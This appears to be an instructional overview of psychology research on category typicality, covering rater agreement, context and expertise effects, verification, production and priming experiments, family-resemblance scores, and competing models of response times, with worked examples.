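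The researchers also asked the students to judge the importance of features, to test whether these personal views come from different ideas about which features matter. If they do, someone who thinks that physical fitness is essential to sport should rate hiking higher than darts. Students had stable personal opinions about features too, but pairs who agreed about a category's features were no more likely than other pairs to agree about its typical members. In the first study, the correlation between agreement about features and agreement about typicality was .07, no higher than the .09 between unrelated categories. None of the five groups in the paper showed a reliable link.

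This result is surprising for prototype theories, according to which a robin is typical because it has the features people consider important for birds. Hampton and Passanisi suggest that people may use separate kinds of knowledge for the two tasks, perhaps remembered examples for typicality and more abstract beliefs for features. But their method is indirect, because they compared pairs of people and did not trace how one person's view of a feature affects their view of an item.

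### Point of view and context

Some disagreement arises because people have different situations in mind. In 1984 Barsalou and Sewell asked American students to rate items from other people's points of view, such as that of a French person, a business person or a hippie. Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, report that students who took the same point of view agreed with each other, but that there was little agreement between points of view. Robins and sparrows were highly typical birds from an American point of view, and swans and peacocks from a Chinese one. These results show that students share ideas about how other people think, but not how people in China would rate the same birds.

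A single sentence can also change the order. In Roth and Shoben (1983), people rated coffee highest, then tea, then milk after reading about secretaries having a drink during a mid-morning break. Milk moved ahead of tea when the sentence was about a truck driver having a drink with a doughnut at a truck stop. In another of their experiments, people read "Mary was very fond of ducks" faster after a sentence about a bird swimming than after one about a bird on a telephone wire.

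Adding one adjective can reverse a typicality ranking. Medin and Shoben found that people judge small spoons to be more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons to be more typical than small wooden ones. Most people probably think of cooking when they read "wooden spoon" and of eating when they read "spoon".

If people who get no context each imagine their own, giving everyone the same one should make them agree more. Yeh and Barsalou (2006) found this in an experiment described in *Typicality*, Dieciuc and Folstein's (2018) review of research on how stable these judgements are. Without a context, pairwise agreement was .45 and test-retest consistency over two weeks was .81. With a context, they rose to .70 and .88. Subtracting agreement from consistency, as before, shows that the lasting personal part fell from .36 to .18, so about half of what looked like personal opinion may have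 been a habit of imagining a particular situation. Part of the increase in agreement could also arise because a context may make some items obviously suitable and others obviously unsuitable, and a wider range of items raises agreement by itself.

Heit and Barsalou (1992), in *An Instantiation Model of Category Typicality and Instability*, propose that people disagree partly because they think of different examples. When judging how typical mammals are of animals, a person may think of one mammal and rate that instead. Someone who thinks of a dog will give a high rating, but someone who thinks of a human may not.

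Heit and Barsalou tested whether typicality ratings of a class can be predicted from ratings of its members. They asked 20 students to name one example of each of seven classes, including mammals, birds and insects. Another 20 rated how typical the classes and all the examples were of animals. For each class, the researchers combined all 20 ratings of each student's example, which gave 400 simulated ratings. The averages of these ratings correlated at .93 with the real averages, and their standard deviations, which measure disagreement, at .92 with the real ones. When they repeated the experiment with foods, the correlations were .89 and .64.

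The model predicts averages better than disagreement, and in the animal experiment it generally underestimated disagreement. It also works better for broad classes such as mammals, where different people may think of very different animals, than for narrow ones such as robins, whose members are much alike.

### Expertise and culture

Experts often rank category members in a different order from novices. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) compared students' typicality ratings of trees with those of taxonomists, landscapers and park maintenance workers. Dieciuc and Folstein report that the students' ratings depended almost entirely on how familiar the trees were. All three expert groups rated less "weedy" trees as more typical, and height also affected the taxonomists' and landscapers' ratings.

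None of these groups relied mainly on how closely a tree resembled other trees. The experts seem to have compared each tree with an ideal, a member that best serves people's purposes for the category. So when students agree on an order, it may be because few of them know much about trees.

Culture has a similar effect. Burnett and colleagues (2005) studied Menominee Native American and European American expert fishermen in Wisconsin. The Menominee fishermen rated sturgeon and trout, which they valued highly, as most typical, while the European Americans preferred game fish. The two groups lived in similar places, and the researchers measured resemblance between fish separately for each group, so the difference probably wasn't only due to which fish they saw.

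Differences in familiarity can matter just as much. Schwanenflugel and Rey (1986) collected ratings from English and Spanish speakers living in Florida. Schuster converted the averages to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most typical. As a fruit, the soursop scored .08 among English speakers and .61 among Spanish speakers, and the mammee scored .04 and .81. Across categories, the two groups' ratings correlated at .64, or .73 after the researchers allowed for differences in familiarity.

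Schuster's comparison of published studies also shows that typicality rankings agree more across countries for some categories than for others. Rosch's fruit ratings correlate at .80 with a German set and .67 with a Spanish one collected decades later. For vegetables, the correlations are only .54 and .42. Schuster suggests that diet is the reason, which is plausible, although the studies also used different lists and instructions.

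### Is typicality constructed for the occasion?

Barsalou concluded from this variation that concepts are "temporary constructs in working memory that are tailored to current situations". On this view, a person who hears the word "bird" selects some of what they know about birds to suit the moment, rather than retrieving a fixed concept, and the typicality ranking comes from that selection. Barsalou called the idea of stable concepts in long-term memory an "analytic fiction".

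Scott replies that disagreement between people is normal, and that the averages for a large group can still be valid, particularly when they predict other psychological effects. Scott argues that only inconsistency within a person might be a problem for stable concepts, and that the evidence for such a problem is weak. Barsalou himself reported that people changed their minds mostly about items of intermediate typicality. People who use the ends of a seven-point scale for the clear cases have several numbers left for everything else, and they may choose a 3 one week and a 5 the next without having changed their concept.

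Schuster's analysis gives this reply some support. An average near either end of a scale is possible only if most ratings are near that end, so ratings of items at the extremes will always look more stable. When Schuster divided each item's standard deviation by the largest possible for its average, people disagreed about as much at the extremes as in the middle, except on some of the most typical items.

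Scott also questions the evidence that context changes a concept. A student who rates drinks for secretaries on a break may be using a new concept, such as "drink that secretaries have in the morning", while the concept of a drink stays the same. This objection is fair, but it makes the stable concept harder to observe, because people outside the laboratory nearly always think about drinks in some context.

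People usually see the whole list on one page, so they could invent a concept to fit it. Scott therefore showed 31 students the items one at a time on a screen, in a random order that mixed ten categories. Another 32 students rated four of the same categories in booklets. The two groups' average ratings correlated at .90 to .95. For the six categories taken from Rosch's study, the screen group's averages also correlated with Rosch's from almost 30 years earlier, at between .81 for toys and .97 for weapons.

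These results show that the average order does not depend on seeing the list. They are weaker evidence against Barsalou, because each student saw a different random sequence, and any effects of the sequence would mostly cancel out in the averages. Pairwise agreement is the better test. For the four shared categories, it was .46 with booklets and .39 on the screen. Nearly all the drop came from fish and animal. Scott points out that both words are ambiguous, since a fish can be a creature or a food, and a list on the page may show which meaning the experimenter intends.

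The gap between test-retest consistency and pairwise agreement is harder for Barsalou to explain. If people built a concept from scratch each time, their second ranking should be no closer to their own first ranking than to a stranger's, but it is much closer. Barsalou can reply that each person builds the concept from the same memories each time, and so gets similar results. But then something stable lies behind the rankings, and the dispute is partly about whether to call it a concept.

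Dieciuc and Folstein try to reconcile the two sides by distinguishing two kinds of typicality. Structural typicality comes from long-term memory, where experience has grouped things that share features. Functional typicality is how well an item suits the present situation, and people work it out at the time. With little context, people rely mostly on structural typicality, so they think of a robin first. When a sentence describes a bird walking across a farmyard, they think of a chicken.

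Studies of semantic dementia, a disease in which people gradually lose their knowledge of what things are, provide some evidence for a stable structure. Patients lose their knowledge of untypical members first. They may deny that a penguin is a bird, accept a butterfly as one, or draw a duck with four legs. In some experiments, a change of viewpoint also had less effect than Barsalou's work would suggest. Kim and Murphy (2011) asked people to think about cigarettes as a smoker would, or as a maker of anti-smoking kits would. This changed which cigarettes they considered ideal, but not which they considered typical.

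The distinction fits most of the findings, but one could easily call any stable result structural and any unstable one functional after the fact. The tree experts are hard to explain, because they used ideals even though nobody gave them a context. Dieciuc and Folstein suggest that experts think of a familiar context automatically. An experiment on brain responses to sentences also went against their expectations. A sentence that strongly suggested palm trees made "pines" easier to process than a less suggestive sentence did, although pines did not fit the scene.

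They propose a test that could count against their view. If people did mental arithmetic while rating, they would have less opportunity to imagine a context and would have to rely on stable structure, so their ratings should agree more. If Barsalou is right that there is no such structure, there is no obvious reason to expect more agreement.

### How to report agreement

A researcher who collects typicality ratings can report agreement as follows:

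1. Give the number of raters and items, say who the raters were, and describe any context in the instructions.
2. Publish the list of items with the average and standard deviation of each, so that readers can see how widely the items range.
3. Remove clear non-members, or report the results with and without them.
4. Check for raters who answered at random and for pairs who agree suspiciously well. Say how many people were left out and why.
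5. Report pairwise agreement for each category separately.
6. Report split-half reliability, averaged over many random splits, with the number of raters in each half.
7. If the conclusions concern individuals, test the same people again after at least a week and report test-retest consistency.
8. Plot the individual ratings of items with middling averages, and look for separate groups of raters.

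The main figures for Scott's clothing ratings would be 31 raters, 20 items, a pairwise agreement of .70 and a split-half reliability of .97 with 15 or 16 raters in each half. The students rated the items in only one session, so we cannot tell whether each would have given the same order a week later.

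## Measuring how fast people verify and name category members

Rosch set two conditions for saying that a category has internal structure. People must be able to judge how good an example each member is, and differences in typicality must affect how they think about the category. Agreement between raters is evidence for the first condition. To test the second, psychologists mostly time people on tasks that don't mention typicality and check whether they respond faster to a robin than to a penguin.

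Psychologists use the phrase "retrieval speed" for several measurements. In a verification task, people judge whether a sentence such as "A robin is a bird" is true. In a production task, they hear the word "bird" and name as many birds as they can. In a priming task, they hear "bird" shortly before making another judgement, and the researcher measures how much the word helped or hindered them. Results from one task may not hold for another. For example, most people would confirm at once that a nectarine is a fruit, but many would not think of it when listing fruits.

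### Verification

To measure verification time, a researcher shows a sentence on a screen and times how long the participant takes to press one key for true or another for false. The participant answers as quickly as possible without making mistakes. The sentences appear in random order, and about half are true. An easy answer usually takes less than a second, so researchers record the times in milliseconds (thousandths of a second).

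In 1973 Rosch gave this task to adults and to boys aged 9 to 11, using six items from each of eight categories that people had rated for typicality. Participants confirmed sentences about the more typical items faster. *Children's Ability to Detect Semantic Contradictions* (Glass, Holyoak and Kossan, 1977) gives "A ball is a toy" as an example of the faster sentences and "A swing is a toy" as an example of the slower ones. It reports that both age groups were faster on the same kind of sentence, and that the boys also made far fewer errors on that kind.

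The difference in time between good and poor examples was much larger for children than for adults. Rosch took this as a sign that children learn that good examples belong to a category before they learn that poor ones do. Glass and colleagues were more cautious about the errors, because the boys were answering under time pressure and a boy who pressed the wrong key for the swing may still have known that it was a toy.

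Glass and colleagues also describe the faster items as those people name more often when listing category members, while Rosch describes them as those people rate as more typical. Both descriptions can be correct, because the two measures usually go together. Comparing balls with swings therefore cannot show whether naming frequency or typicality affects speed.

In 1973, Rips, Shoben and Smith confirmed and extended Rosch's findings using 12 members of each of three categories. They also tried to predict verification times from distances in meaning. According to Chaigneau's master's thesis (1995), they and their colleagues placed birds and mammals on two-dimensional maps, where closer words are more alike in meaning. One dimension seemed to represent size and the other ferocity. Distances on the maps, such as the distance from "lion" to "mammal", predicted times in several experiments, but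 sometimes very weakly. Caramazza, Hersh and Torgerson reported correlations as low as −.17 in 1976, which would account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in times.

*On the Representation and Use of Semantic Categories* (Schatz, 1976) reports that Rips and colleagues also found that people were faster to confirm that something was an animal than that it was a mammal. Collins and Quillian had predicted the opposite. They proposed that people store categories in a hierarchy and take time to move up each level, so "an oak is a tree" should be faster to confirm than "an oak is a plant". Because the category word can affect the time in ways that are hard to predict, a researcher comparing a robin with a penguin should use the same category word for both.

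### Computing the typicality effect

The typicality effect is the mean time for the less typical items minus the mean time for the more typical ones. This table shows the calculation using invented times, in milliseconds, for three people who each judged four birds.

| Person | Robin | Sparrow | Ostrich | Penguin | Typicality effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 700 | 720 | 760 | 820 | 80 |
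| Ben | 900 | 940 | 960 | 1,000 | 60 |
| Carla | 620 | 680 | 740 | 760 | 100 |
| Mean | 740 | 780 | 820 | 860 | 80 |

Ana took 710 milliseconds on average for the robin and the sparrow and 790 for the ostrich and the penguin, so her typicality effect is 80 milliseconds. The mean effect for all three people is also 80 milliseconds.

Each person should judge both typical and untypical items, because people differ so much in overall speed. Ben was slower to confirm that a robin is a bird than Ana was to confirm that a penguin is. If Ben had judged only the typical birds and Ana only the untypical ones, the effect would have been 790 − 920 = −130 milliseconds, and the researcher would have concluded that people are faster with penguins.

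With a longer list, a researcher can instead correlate each item's mean time with its mean typicality rating. This uses all the items, including the middling ones, and avoids drawing an arbitrary line between typical and atypical. On Rosch's scale the correlation should be positive, because a higher number means a poorer example.

### Choosing the false sentences

The false sentences keep people from succeeding by always answering "true". Researchers are usually more interested in the times for true sentences, but these times depend on what the false ones are like.

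People generally take longer to reject a false sentence when its two terms are related. Lotto, Job and Rumiati give the example that people take longer to reject "A canary is a mammal" than "A canary is a car". If the terms in every false sentence are unrelated, participants can answer "true" whenever the two terms are related, without deciding about membership. McCloskey and Glucksberg found in 1979 that when all the false sentences were of this unrelated kind, people responded faster to the true sentences, and the difference in response time between typical and untypical members was smaller. Researchers who want to measure typicality effects should therefore include some false sentences with related terms, and compare the size of effects only between experiments with similar false sentences.

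How quickly people reject a false sentence depends on more than how closely related its two categories are. Glass and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults rejected sentences such as "Some fruits are hills" fastest, followed by "Some fruits are vegetables", then "Some fruits are flowers". Fruits are more closely related to vegetables than to flowers, but people are used to contrasting fruits with vegetables, and Glass and colleagues suggest that this helps them reject the sentence quickly.

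They then read similar sentences to 69 children and let them take as long as they liked to answer. First graders correctly rejected 99 per cent of the absurd sentences, 87 per cent of those with a familiar contrast ("Some apples are oranges") and 68 per cent of the others ("Some apples are vegetables"). By third grade, children rejected 87 per cent of the sentences with a familiar contrast and 85 per cent of the others. First graders made the most errors on the kind of sentence that adults reject most slowly.

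Glass and colleagues also asked the children to match the words in the false sentences to pictures, and none of them made a mistake. This check is useful in any verification experiment, since people who don't know what a sampan is may be slow to judge that it is a vehicle.

### Choosing and presenting the words

People take longer to read longer words, and good examples often have short names. In the table, "robin" has five letters and the other three birds have seven each, so part of the 80-millisecond difference could be reading time. Among the birds with seven-letter names, responses took 780 milliseconds for "sparrow" and an average of 840 for "ostrich" and "penguin", a difference of 60 milliseconds. In a real experiment, the researcher should match the typical and untypical items for word length, frequency and familiarity, or include these in the statistical analysis.

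The order of presentation also affects what response times measure. Someone who reads "A robin is a..." can guess the next word, especially if the experiment uses only a few categories and repeats them. The response time then partly reflects how easily "robin" brings "bird" to mind. Researchers can prevent this by showing the category name first, leaving it on screen, and presenting all the items for that category one after another. Participants can't easily guess which item will come next, and they don't have to read a new category name each time.

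Each item should appear only once. A person who has just confirmed that a penguin is a bird may remember the answer when the penguin comes up again, which would reduce the typicality effect.

### Errors and slow answers

Researchers usually calculate mean times from correct answers only and report error rates separately. They need both because people can answer faster by being less careful. Under time pressure, people tend to be slower and make more errors on untypical items, such as penguins, than on typical ones, such as robins. Extra care does not explain the difference in speed, because it should reduce errors on the untypical items.

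Some psychologists see the link between slow answers and errors as evidence that categories have fuzzy boundaries, since an unclear case should be both slow and error-prone. Chaigneau tested a simpler explanation, that the link arises because researchers normally combine answers from many people, who disagree about what belongs to a category. If a third of participants sincerely believe that a rug is not furniture, the researcher will count their answers as errors, although none of them made a mistake.

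When Chaigneau controlled for disagreement about membership, the correlation between response time and errors fell significantly for both furniture and vehicles. The remaining correlation was not significantly different from zero for furniture, and it accounted for only 6 per cent of the variation in errors for vehicles. These results suggest that a high error rate for an item is often a sign that people disagree about whether it belongs to the category. One solution is to ask participants about each item again after the timed task, without time pressure, and count a timed answer as an error only if it contradicts the same person's untimed answer.

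Very slow answers cause a different problem because they distort the mean. Most answers in a verification task take a similar amount of time, but a few take much longer, perhaps because the person's attention wandered. If someone's times for five birds are 700, 720, 740, 760 and 3,000 milliseconds, the mean is 1,184, which isn't close to any of them, while the median is 740.

To reduce the influence of extreme response times, researchers can use medians or set limits before they look at the results. They might discard answers faster than 250 milliseconds, which are probably accidental key presses, and count anything slower than 3,000 milliseconds as 3,000. Response times for untypical items are slower and vary more, so a strict upper limit changes more of them and makes the typicality effect look smaller. It is therefore worth checking that the effect remains with different limits.

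### Analysing by person and by item

A typicality effect should hold for people who did not take part and for items that were not on the list, so researchers often test it twice. In the analysis by person, they average over the items and check whether the effect is consistent across people. In the analysis by item, they average over the people and check whether responses are consistently faster for typical items than for atypical ones.

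In the table, all three people were slower with the untypical birds. The analysis by item is much less convincing, because if the order of the four birds' times were random, the robin and the sparrow would have the two shortest times one time in six. Testing a hundred more people would give more precise times for these four birds, but it would not show whether people respond faster to typical birds in general than to untypical ones.

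In a study by Glass and colleagues, first graders rejected false sentences with a familiar contrast more often than the other related false sentences. This difference was significant in the analysis by child (p < .01) but not at the .05 level in the analysis by item (p < .10), because there were only eight sentences of each kind. We can be fairly confident that other first graders would show the same difference with these sentences, but less confident that it would appear with new ones.

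### Production

In a production task, the researcher gives people a category name and a fixed time, and asks them to list members. This gives three measures for each item:

- Production frequency is the share of people who name the item. If 80 out of 100 people name the robin, its production frequency is .8.
- Output order is the item's average position in the lists that include it.
- Production latency is the time a person takes to come up with the item, measured from the category name or from the previous item.

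Production frequency is the easiest measure to collect, because it needs only written lists. Battig and Montague's 1969 tables, from which Rosch took her items, list it for 56 categories. In most categories, people name a few items very often and many others rarely, so researchers often use the logarithm of the frequency, adding 1 to each count to include items nobody named.

Output order can be misleading for rare items. Suppose two people out of 100 name the kiwi, and both name it first because they have just been to New Zealand. Its average position is 1, ahead of the robin, which 80 people name at an average position of 2. Researchers should therefore report output order together with production frequency.

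Naming latency is harder to interpret than verification time because it depends on what the person has just said. People often name several similar items in quick succession and then pause before starting on another group. Someone may say "duck" half a second after "goose" but take five seconds to get from "goose" to "robin". The time to the first item avoids this problem, but it gives only one measurement per person.

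People also name typical items more often when they list members of a category. In 1976, Rosch and two colleagues compared typicality ratings with production frequency in eight categories and found a significant positive correlation in all of them. Production frequency was also somewhat related to how common the words are in English, but typicality was not. For example, "chicken" is a much more common word than "bluejay", but the students in Uyeda and Mandler's study rated the bluejay 2.14 as a bird and the chicken 4.32, where lower ratings mean more typical.

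Rosch also reports that people tend to list more typical members of a category earlier. After learning made-up categories in which they saw every item equally often, people still listed the most typical items first and most frequently. How often people encounter items therefore does not fully explain why typical ones come to mind first.

Production frequency correlates with typicality ratings but is not a substitute for them. Kellar and Kellas found a difference between the two in a 1978 memory experiment, which Uyeda and Mandler describe. When people memorise several lists of similar words, they remember fewer from each new list, but they improve again if the kind of word changes. In the experiment, recall improved when the lists switched between typical and untypical members of a category, but not when they switched between frequently and rarely named ones.

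Researchers can also reverse the task by giving people an item and asking which categories it belongs to. Rosch and Mervis had people list three categories for each item and measured how far the most common answer led the next two. Schatz reports that this lead correlated strongly with typicality. For example, when given a telephone, which is not a very typical piece of furniture, people varied in where they placed "furniture" among their answers.

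### Priming

Rosch used priming to find out whether people think of anything in particular when they hear a category name, which verification and production tasks do not show. The method came from experiments in which people decided whether two letters were the same. In 1971, Beller showed people a letter two seconds before the pair, and they answered faster. Seeing a capital A first also helped with a pair of small a's, so people must have prepared for more than the shape they had seen.

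Rosch argued that hearing a word can speed up an answer only if the word gives some of the information needed for that answer. If "bird" makes people think of something like a robin, hearing it should help them respond to robins, but it should help less with penguins or even slow them down.

In the second of her nine experiments, Rosch showed people pairs of pictures or pairs of words and asked whether both items belonged to the same category. The items were good, middling or poor examples according to the ratings from the first experiment. Some pairs were identical, such as two robins. Others contained two different members of the same category, and others contained members of different categories. On some trials, people heard the category name two seconds before the pair appeared.

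The priming effect here is the response time without the category name minus the time with it. For identical pairs, hearing the name made people faster with good examples of the category and slower with poor ones. For the other pairs, the name helped by about the same amount whether the examples were good or poor.

Rosch considered two objections to this result. The first was that people did not count the poor examples as members, which the third experiment ruled out. The second was that the poor examples were closer to other categories than the good ones were. Rosch accepted this, but argued that it is part of what makes them poor examples. The best members of a category share the most attributes with its other members and the fewest with members of other categories.

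The other objection was that the name might have affected people only after they saw the pair, by helping them decide on an answer. In the fourth experiment, 20 students therefore heard the name just as the pair appeared, so they had no time to prepare. An effect that came only from preparation should then disappear, so any effect that remained would have to come at least partly from the decision.

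Rosch concluded from the two experiments that the effect on identical pairs came from something people prepared when they heard the category name, and that what they prepared was more like good examples of the category than poor ones. For the other pairs, the name also affected the decision, so the experiments could not separate this influence from that of preparation. The argument depends on comparing the two timings, because an experiment that gave the name only in advance could not show that people had prepared anything.

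The remaining experiments investigated what people prepare:

- In the fifth, people had to say whether the two items were physically identical, and hearing the category name no longer had an effect. Rosch inferred that people process the items differently when they need to compare only their appearance. A memory test in the sixth experiment supported this.
- In the seventh, people did not know whether they would see words or pictures. The results gave no sign that they prepared differently for each.
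- In the eighth, Rosch varied the time between the name and the pair, because two seconds might have been long enough to hide small differences. This time there was some evidence that people prepare differently for words and pictures, and that they are ready for pictures sooner.
- In the ninth, people practised at length with a small set of good and poor examples that they had memorised, so that Rosch could study the effect of familiarity with the items.

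The result of the fifth experiment differed from that of Rosch's earlier work with colours, in which the name still had an effect when people judged only whether two patches were identical. That effect was already significant when the word came 200 milliseconds before the patches, less than half the time psychologists usually estimate people need to form a visual image. The word "red" seems to prepare people for a particular appearance, and "furniture" for something more abstract.

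However, some everyday categories may be more like colours. Wagor (1988), in *Cross-Category Differences in the Availability of Perceptual and Semantic Information*, asked 20 students to judge whether two pictures were identical. Half saw pictures from categories whose members look alike, such as insects and vehicles, and the others saw pictures from more varied categories, such as furniture and sports equipment. The students heard either the category name or the word "ready" about two seconds before each pair.

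For categories whose members look alike, the name had a priming effect of 27 milliseconds, reducing the mean time for identical pairs from 670 to 643 milliseconds. It also made people 28 milliseconds slower to say that two different members, such as a bus and a motorcycle, were not identical. Wagor attributes this to the name drawing attention to the features that members share, which makes different members harder to tell apart. The name showed no sign of a benefit for the more varied categories, where identical pairs took 623 milliseconds without it and 625 with it.

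These results limit Rosch's conclusion to categories whose members look fairly different from each other. They do not show whether the name would help less with poor examples, because all of Wagor's pictures showed highly typical items. To test that, an experimenter needs to time responses to both good and poor examples, with and without the name. If the name sped up responses to robins by 30 milliseconds and slowed responses to penguins by 10, the effect of typicality on priming would be 30 − (−10) = 40 milliseconds.

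## Finding out what the ranking and the speed depend on

A robin differs from a penguin in more than typicality. It shares more attributes with other birds, more people name it when they list birds, and most people see robins more often. Any of these differences might explain why people rate the robin as the better example, or why they confirm faster that it is a bird. To separate the explanations, researchers measure all the differences for many items and control for some of them statistically, or they choose items that differ in only one respect.

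### Family resemblance

Wittgenstein doubted that all games have any one feature in common. He suggested that they are linked by family resemblance, meaning that each game shares something with some of the others, as members of a family do. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, made this idea measurable. They expected the most typical members of a category to share the most attributes with its other members and the fewest with members of other categories.

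They took 20 items from each of six categories, choosing them to cover the full range of Rosch's typicality ratings. Each of 400 students saw six items, one from each category, and had a minute and a half to list the attributes of each. Each item was therefore described by 20 students. Two judges then corrected the lists. They deleted attributes that were obviously false, and when an attribute listed for one item was obviously true of another, they credited it to both. The judges could not add attributes of their own, and they gave no credit if either was unsure.

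Each attribute's weight was the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20. An item's family resemblance score is the sum of the weights of its attributes. The following table shows the calculation for four vehicles, using invented attributes.

| Attribute | Car | Truck | Bicycle | Sled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries people | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Has wheels | 3 | 3 | 3 | – |
| Has an engine | 2 | 2 | – | – |
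| Has a windshield | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| Takes people to work | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Attributes of one vehicle only | – | 1 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 |
| Score | 13 | 12 | 11 | 8 |

Every vehicle here has five attributes, so the car scores highest only because other vehicles share more of its attributes. In the real lists, items in a category also had about the same number of attributes, but fewer of the other members shared the attributes of the poorer examples. If students had written more about the things they knew best, the familiar items would have had longer lists.

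The score increases as much when an attribute goes from one item to two as when it goes from 18 to 19, but people may not weigh attributes this way. Rosch and Mervis therefore also calculated a score from the natural logarithms of the weights. In the example, the car's score becomes ln 4 + ln 3 + 3 ln 2, or 4.56, and the sled's becomes ln 4, or 1.39. Both scores had high Spearman correlations with typicality.

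| Category | Correlation with typicality | Correlation using logarithms | Attributes shared by the five most typical items | Attributes shared by the five least typical items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | .94 | .93 | 9 | 0 |
| Vehicle | .92 | .90 | 36 | 2 |
| Clothing | .91 | .88 | 21 | 0 |
| Furniture | .88 | .84 | 13 | 2 |
| Fruit | .85 | .88 | 16 | 0 |
| Vegetable | .84 | .86 | 3 | 0 |

Four categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 items, and two had none. Some of these attributes, such as "you eat it" for fruit, are also true of many things outside the category. Yet people who heard about the experiment usually insisted that the members must have many attributes in common. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people think of the best examples when they hear the category name, and those do have many attributes in common.

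The other half of the hypothesis was harder to test because people could not say what furniture contrasts with, so Rosch and Mervis relied on the task in which people listed three categories for each item. How far the expected category led the others correlated with typicality, from .67 for vegetables to .83 for furniture. Typicality also correlated with shared attributes within narrower categories. For pictures of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, the correlations ranged from .69 for lamps to .94 for cars.

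These correlations are high partly because the items ranged so widely in typicality. They also can't show that shared attributes cause typicality, since people had learned the categories long before the experiment. Experiments with artificial categories can show this. *Issues in Semantic Memory* (Shoben, Rips and Smith, 1978) describes one in which Rosch, Simpson and Miller taught people to sort 12 strings of letters into two categories. Strings that shared more letters with the rest of their category were easier to learn. People also classified them faster, rated them as more typical and produced them more often from memory. The results were similar even when people saw the less typical strings more often during learning. Shared attributes are therefore enough to produce the usual typicality effects, although other factors may also contribute outside the laboratory.

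### Ideals and frequency

In 1985 Barsalou compared shared attributes with two other possible influences on typicality. One was how close an item comes to the ideal for its category. The other was frequency of instantiation, or how often people come across an item as a member of the category. Frequency of instantiation is different from familiarity. Most people are very familiar with chickens, for example, but come across them more often as food than as birds. Barsalou found that ideals and frequency of instantiation also predicted typicality.

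Ideals are especially important in goal-derived categories, which people put together for a purpose, such as things to eat on a diet. The ideal diet food has no calories, so celery should be a better example than a food with an average number of calories for the category. Celery doesn't otherwise have to resemble the other diet foods. In these categories, shared attributes did not predict typicality once the analysis accounted for ideals and frequency of instantiation.

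Typicality also depends on different things in role-governed categories, according to *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?*. Guest is one such category, because guests share a role but may otherwise be quite unlike each other. The high correlations for furniture and fruit therefore do not show that family resemblance determines typicality in every category. They may not even hold for everyone who uses the same category, because experts on trees and fish seem to rank members partly by how closely they match an ideal.

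### Three accounts of speed

Explaining why people confirm typical items faster requires an account of what they do between reading a sentence and pressing a key. Smith, Shoben and Rips proposed in 1974 that people compare features in up to two stages:

1. They compare all the features of the two words and judge how similar they are overall, without considering which features are defining.
2. If the similarity is very high, as with a robin and a bird, they answer "true" at once. If it is very low, as with a pencil and a bird, they answer "false" at once.
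3. If the similarity is in between, as with a penguin or a bat, they go on to check whether the item has all the defining features of the category. This is slower but more reliable.

If the first stage takes time t₁, the second takes t₂, and people need the second on a proportion p of trials, the mean response time is t₁ + p × t₂, not counting the time to read the words and press the key. Suppose the second stage takes 280 milliseconds and people need it for 10 per cent of the sentences about robins and 60 per cent of those about penguins. They will then respond 140 milliseconds more slowly on average to the sentences about penguins (0.5 × 280).

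The 280-millisecond figure is the researchers' estimate for small categories such as bird and fruit. For large categories such as animal and plant, which should have fewer defining features to check, they estimated 161 milliseconds. Another way of fitting the model gave 311 milliseconds for small categories and 245 for large ones. Both differences are in the direction they predicted, but an earlier experiment, which they analysed differently, found no significant effect of category size.

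McCloskey and Glucksberg proposed instead in 1979 that people check one property after another, count each match as evidence for membership and each mismatch as evidence against it, and answer when they have enough evidence either way. In a simplified version of this model, a person answers "true" when matches lead by three and "false" when mismatches lead by three. A more careful person might wait for a lead of five. The table shows the average number of properties each would check if every property had the same chance of matching.

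| Chance that a property matches | Checks needed for a lead of three | Correct answers | Checks needed for a lead of five | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .9 (typical member) | 3.7 | 99.9% | 6.2 | over 99.9% |
| .7 (untypical member) | 6.4 | 93% | 12.1 | 99% |
| .5 (borderline item) | 9 | – | 25 | – |

In this model, borderline items take longest, and the same person may accept such an item one day and reject it the next, because the answer depends on which properties come to mind. When people are more careful, the typicality effect grows from 2.7 checks to 5.9. False items show the same pattern in reverse, so an unrelated item with a .1 chance of matching takes 3.7 checks to reject, and a related one with a .3 chance takes 6.4.

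Other psychologists proposed that people search a network of associations, in which "robin" has a stored link to "bird", so they don't have to work out the answer from features. In Glass and Holyoak's 1975 version, people search the links in an order that depends on how often they have met the words together. They therefore find the link between robin and bird quickly. They may find the link from chicken to animal before the one from chicken to bird, which would explain why they are slow to confirm that a chicken is a bird. To reject a false sentence, they look for a stored contradiction, such as the fact that robins and chickens are separate kinds of bird.

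| Sentence | Two-stage comparison | Evidence accumulation | Associative search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A robin is a bird" | Fast, usually one stage | Fast, because most evidence agrees | Fast, because the link is strong |
| "A penguin is a bird" | Slower, often two stages | Slower, because the evidence is mixed | Slower, because the link is weak |
| "A bookend is furniture" | Slow, but consistent if the defining features are clear | Very slow and inconsistent | Depends on whether the person has stored a link |
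| "A bat is a bird" | Slow and sometimes wrong | Slow and sometimes wrong | Fast if the contradiction is easy to find |

All three accounts predict that people will confirm a typical item faster than an untypical one, so this result doesn't favour any of them. Chaigneau points out that response times can support several interpretations, depending on what else a theory assumes. Answers about borderline items are more informative. In McCloskey and Glucksberg's study, some students changed their minds about bookends, as the evidence-accumulation account predicts. The two-stage account can explain these changes only if people are unsure which features are defining.

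### Tests with false sentences

False sentences that pair related categories also distinguish between the accounts. Holyoak and Glass asked people to complete sentences such as "All women are..." with a word that made them false. In one set of sentences, an average of 35 per cent of people gave the common completions, such as "men", and 5 per cent gave the rare ones, such as "babies". Absurd completions, such as "chairs" for "All birds are...", were about as rare, at 4 per cent.

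If people reject sentences by searching for a contradiction, they should reject the common completions fastest and be slow to reject both the rare and the absurd ones. If the two-stage account is right, people should be slower when the words are more closely related. On a seven-point scale, people rated the relatedness of the common pairs 4.88, the rare pairs 4.47 and the absurd pairs 1.76, so on this account the common completions should be the slowest to reject.

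Shoben and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 20 students. The students rejected the absurd sentences fastest, then the common completions, and the rare completions slowest. Associative search correctly predicted that common completions would be rejected faster than rare ones, but not that absurd ones would be rejected fastest. The two-stage account correctly predicted that the absurd sentences would be fastest, but it got the order of the other two wrong.

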